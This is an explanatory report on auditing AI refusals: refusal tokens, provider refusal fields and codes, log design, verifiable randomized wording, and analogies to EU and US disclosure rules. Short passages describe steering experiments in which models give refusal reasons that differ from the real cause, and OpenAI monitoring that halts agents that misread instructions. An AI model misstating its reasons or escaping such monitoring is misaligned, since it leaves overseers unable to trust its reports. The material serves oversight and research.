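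Randomized wording doesn't affect audits of whether or how often a system refuses if the evaluator recognizes every refusal and each test is a separate conversation. An auditor can still measure how often a system refuses nurses' questions about overdoses, compare two groups of users, or check whether an update made the system stricter. Fixed wording wouldn't make these results more stable, because the system's decision to refuse can still change when its refusal message is fixed.

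Longer conversations are an exception because the model's input includes its earlier replies. A differently worded refusal therefore alters that input slightly, which could change a borderline decision later in the conversation. To repeat such a conversation exactly, an auditor would have to insert the original refusal instead of letting the system draw a new one.

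## Can the message vary while the record stays fixed?

Varied wording causes auditors trouble mainly when the message is the only record of a refusal. A system can avoid this by keeping a separate record in a fixed format, whatever words the user sees.

The message can be a poor record of why a model refused even when nobody randomizes it. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, ten requests about its hidden instructions. As it responded, they added to its internal activity the direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary questions. Phrases about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 when they added a random direction of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the requests but gave different reasons. When asked for its safety guidelines,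 it now replied that it would not assist with illegal or harmful activities.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a test in which researchers switched off the internal features most associated with questions about the model itself. A phrase-based count of refusals fell from 100% to 35%, although a judge found the model still refused or deflected 90% of these questions. The researchers also found that the kind of reason a model mostly gave depended on which internal direction they strengthened. These were laboratory interventions, so they don't show how often ordinary refusals give a wrong reason.

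### A marker before the reply

In 2024, researchers proposed refusal tokens, an early way to separate the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. They trained a model to produce a special token before it refuses, and to refuse when that token is present. Software can then read the decision from that token and ignore the wording.

The token also lets a developer adjust when the model refuses. The software reads the probability *p* that the model gives to the refusal token, and has the model refuse if *p* is above a chosen threshold. A request with *p* = 0.3 gets an answer if the threshold is 0.5 and a refusal if it is 0.2. Because the software compares *p* with the threshold instead of drawing the token at random, sampling no longer affects the decision, though it can still vary the words that follow. A developer can also train several tokens, one for each type of refusal, so that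 each token serves as a simple reason code.

Khindkar and Povarova describe a 2026 follow-up by Alagharu and colleagues, who trained a model with such category tokens, found separate internal directions for the categories and used them to control several kinds of refusal. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) gave the marker a different meaning in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*. Their model produces the marker whenever the model is writing harmful content or is about to, so the marker can appear halfway through an answer. The marker describes the content, and the provider's software still determines whether to stop the reply.

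A refusal token doesn't record requests that a guard stopped before the model ran. The model could also produce the token and then answer anyway, so an auditor would have to compare a sample of tokens with the replies.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Both companies now report some refusals in separate fields. At first, Anthropic told the developer's software only that a classifier had refused, with no message or category. It now lists five categories: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (requests for the model's internal reasoning) and "general_harms". If a refusal doesn't fit a named category, the field is empty. The record doesn't include a policy version or the specific rule within the category.

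The codes cover only refusals by a safety classifier, because Anthropic returns Claude's own refusals as ordinary text. In the tests of Claude Opus 5 described earlier, a program that counted only the codes would have missed about half of the refusals.

Other counts can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that a classifier refusal is a normal response, not an error, so software that monitors only errors will miss it. Batch jobs list a refused request as "succeeded". If a second model answers instead, the response records which model declined and in which category. But for about an hour afterward, the service can send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model. Those turns don't count as refusals because no model declined them, even though the first model never received them.

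OpenAI has a separate field for the kind of refusal that Anthropic leaves as ordinary text. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes replies follow a fixed data format. A refusal may not fit that format, so it arrives in its own field, which *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* presents as a way for software to detect refusals. In OpenAI's reference page, the refusal has a type, which is always "refusal", and the text, but no category.

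An empty refusal field doesn't mean the content was harmless. One example in *The refusal in the API is always null*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows an empty field beside a completed summary of an article about explosives. The field was empty because the model had not refused.

OpenAI also uses error codes for some checks. *Cybersecurity checks* gives one for requests that OpenAI blocks over suspicious activity. *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that can stop an AI agent when it may have misread its instructions, and tells developers to match the error code "rather than the message text".

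| Event | What the developer's software receives | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic classifier declines | A refusal signal, a category or an empty field, and an explanation that may change | The policy version and the exact rule |
| Claude declines | Ordinary text | Any sign that it is a refusal |
| An OpenAI model declines | Text labelled as a refusal | The category |
| OpenAI's content filter cuts off a reply | The reason "content_filter" | The category |
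| OpenAI blocks a request over suspicious cyber activity | The error code "cyber_policy" | The exact rule |

AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists separate codes for an intervention by the developer's guard and for filtered content, which helps an auditor tell which component acted.

### A minimal log entry

An auditor needs a fuller record than these fields provide. Suppose the library chatbot's guard refuses a question about a neighbour's loans. The library could log this:

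| Field | Example | How an auditor could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Match a complaint to an event |
| Decision | Refused | Count refusals without reading them |
| Component | Guard, prompt check | Separate the guard from the model |
| Policy version | 14 | Separate a rule change from a change in what visitors ask |
| Reason code | Another reader's records | Check whether the rule fits the request |
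| Template number | 3 | Check how the system chose the sentence |
| Text shown | "That's a request I'm unable to help with." | Compare it with a visitor's screenshot |

The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) shows why several of these fields matter. It runs at Uber and checks both requests and replies. Developers can set it to block harmless off-topic questions as well as attacks, and Uber keeps refining its rules with live traffic. The number of blocks alone wouldn't show whether attacks had increased, more customers had asked off-topic questions or the rules had changed.

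The log entry is easy to fill in when a guard refuses, because the guard can record which rule it applied. If the model declines in its own words, there is no template number, and the reason it states may not be the real cause. The decision field then depends on a refusal token or a judge, so the log can contain the same counting errors that studies do. The log should record how the system identified the refusal, and leave the reason code empty if the reason is unknown.

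The closest documented example is OpenAI's record of safety alerts about agents. It includes the time, the model, identifiers for the request and response, and one of four fixed error types. A short description is based on the error type, and OpenAI can add a generated explanation for some customers, so the error type stays fixed while some of the wording varies. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the short description is empty, but the record still includes the error type.

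One field in that record shows that OpenAI has registered a block, but not that the agent stopped. A refusal log has the same problem if it records the guard's decision but not what reached the user, and this is a good reason to store the text shown. Storing the visitor's request as well would make the log more useful but also more intrusive, especially in a library. If auditors need to link refusals given to the same person, the developer can use a scrambled identifier. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends this for the user identifiers that developers send with requests.

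The provider writes the log, so an auditor also has to check that it is complete. The auditor can send test requests and check that each refusal appears in the log. If the provider leaves out 5% of refusals at random, 59 refused tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the provider can't recognize the tests.

### Randomization that an auditor can repeat

If the system drew a sentence at random and stored its number, the auditor would have to trust that the draw was random and that the system didn't, for example, give curter sentences to some visitors. A secret key removes the need for that trust.

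The server gives each request an identifier and combines it with the key using HMAC, a standard function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. For a pool of ten sentences numbered 0 to 9, the choice is

template number = HMAC(key, request identifier) mod 10

"Mod 10" means the remainder after division by ten. If the function returned 4,817,263, the remainder would be 3 and the visitor would see sentence 3. Real outputs are far larger, up to 78 digits in a common version, so each sentence is almost exactly equally likely. The same key and identifier always give the same number, so an auditor who has both can recompute every choice.

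How the identifier is chosen determines whether the wording repeats. If each request has a new identifier, a visitor who asks the same question twice will usually see two different sentences. If the server computes the identifier from the visitor's account and the text of the question, the visitor will see the same sentence both times, though another visitor may see a different one. One person's repeated refusals would then look less arbitrary. In either case, the server has to set the identifier, because a visitor who controlled it could change the wording by trying different values.

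The log also has to record the key and pool versions. If the library adds an eleventh sentence, the remainder after division by eleven will match the old remainder only about 9% of the time. An auditor who checked old refusals against the new pool would find apparent errors in the other 91%.

The key can also help with attribution when the model uses the same sentences as the guard, which defeats exact matching. All the guard's refusals will match the recomputed number, but a refusal from the model will match only by chance, one time in ten. If *N* refusals use sentences from the pool and *G* of them come from the guard, the expected number of matches is

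*M* = *G* + (*N* − *G*)/10

so *G* is about (10*M* − *N*)/9. In the earlier example, the guard blocked 28 requests and the model refused 34. Even if all 62 refusals used sentences from the pool, the auditor would find about 31 matches and estimate that (310 − 62)/9, or about 28, came from the guard. This recovers the total fairly well, but it can't settle where every single refusal came from.

A match is also weak evidence that a screenshot is real. Someone who forges a refusal with a sentence from the pool has a one in ten chance of picking the right one. The stored text would not help if the dispute were about whether the log was correct. The provider could also cheat by changing the sentence in one log entry and then trying keys until one fits, which would take only about ten tries. The provider can rule this out by publishing a fingerprint of the key in advance, so that the auditor can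 later confirm that the key is the original.

All of this verifies the wording. It doesn't show that the system was right to refuse, or that the reason code is correct.

### Who should see the reason code?

A reason code shows a prober the cause of a refusal even if the message doesn't state it. Anthropic's field has six possible values, counting the empty one, so it can reveal at most about 2.6 bits per refusal. The categories are broad, which limits how much a prober learns about what to change.

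The decision is less sensitive, because a person can already recognize a plain refusal. A public label marked only "refused" would therefore reveal little. It would remove the small protection that varied wording offers against crude automated judges, but it would let every evaluator count refusals without searching for a list of phrases.

For the reason, a provider can choose between three levels of access.

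| Who sees the codes | What outsiders can check | What a prober learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The stated cause of any refusal | The category of each refusal | Detailed codes would guide attacks |
| Vetted researchers | The same, within the terms of their access | Nothing, unless a researcher leaks it | Vetting takes time and may exclude critics |
| Nobody, but the provider publishes totals | Trends in each category | Very little, if the totals cover long periods | Nobody outside can investigate a single complaint |

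Totals are safe only if the provider updates them rarely. If each category had a live counter, a prober could send one request and see which number went up. Monthly totals would hide a single request among many others, except in rare categories.

Anthropic is close to the first row, since developers receive the category with each classifier refusal. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme already reviews security professionals before giving them access to more capable models, and each approval covers a specific person or service, project and product. A similar review could decide who receives detailed reason codes. ChatGPT users learn much less. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells them that a check may delay or withhold a reply, and that a notice about it doesn't by itself mean they broke the rules.

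### Statements of reasons in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act combines explanations to individual users, a public database and data access for vetted researchers. Under Article 17, a hosting service such as a social network must give users a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts what they posted. The statement must include the facts, the law or contract term the service relied on, and whether the service used automated means. It must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. Services don't have to provide a statement for deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

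Article 24 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to send their statements to a public database with personal data removed. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request further data from the largest platforms, which can ask for changes to a request if sharing the data would seriously weaken their security. These rules were written for material that users post, and a chatbot's refusal to write something doesn't clearly fall under them.

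Standard categories haven't made the European records reliable. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. The platforms followed the database's structure only in part, and a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all the data from X. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the format left platforms wide discretion over what to disclose. A provider that fills in its own refusal codes would have the same discretion, so auditors would need to check a sample of codes against the refused requests.

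### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law sets a stricter standard for individual explanations. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Citing internal policies or saying that the applicant's credit score was too low isn't enough. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

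The regulation includes a sample form with stock reasons, such as insufficient income for the amount requested. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, said in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons even when their use of complex algorithms makes this difficult. In a second circular, in 2023, it said that lenders can't pick the nearest item on the sample form if it doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cuts a credit limit because of what a customer bought would probably need to say more than "purchasing history". The requirement for specific reasons is in the regulation itself, which the circulars only interpret.

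By this standard, "general_harms" or "this request breaks our safety policy" would be too vague. However, lenders lose little when an applicant acts on the reason, for instance by paying off a debt, while AI providers risk more when a prober learns which rule blocked a request for dangerous instructions. The case for specific reasons is therefore stronger when the library chatbot declines an off-topic question than when a guard blocks a request about biological weapons.

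Mortgage lending also uses tiered disclosure. Many US lenders have to report why they turned down each mortgage application, using a short list of codes with space for a written reason if none fits. The public can see the codes, but the regulator withholds the written reasons to protect applicants' privacy. It also withholds credit scores, so outsiders can count how often lenders cite poor credit history but can't easily check whether the lenders were right.
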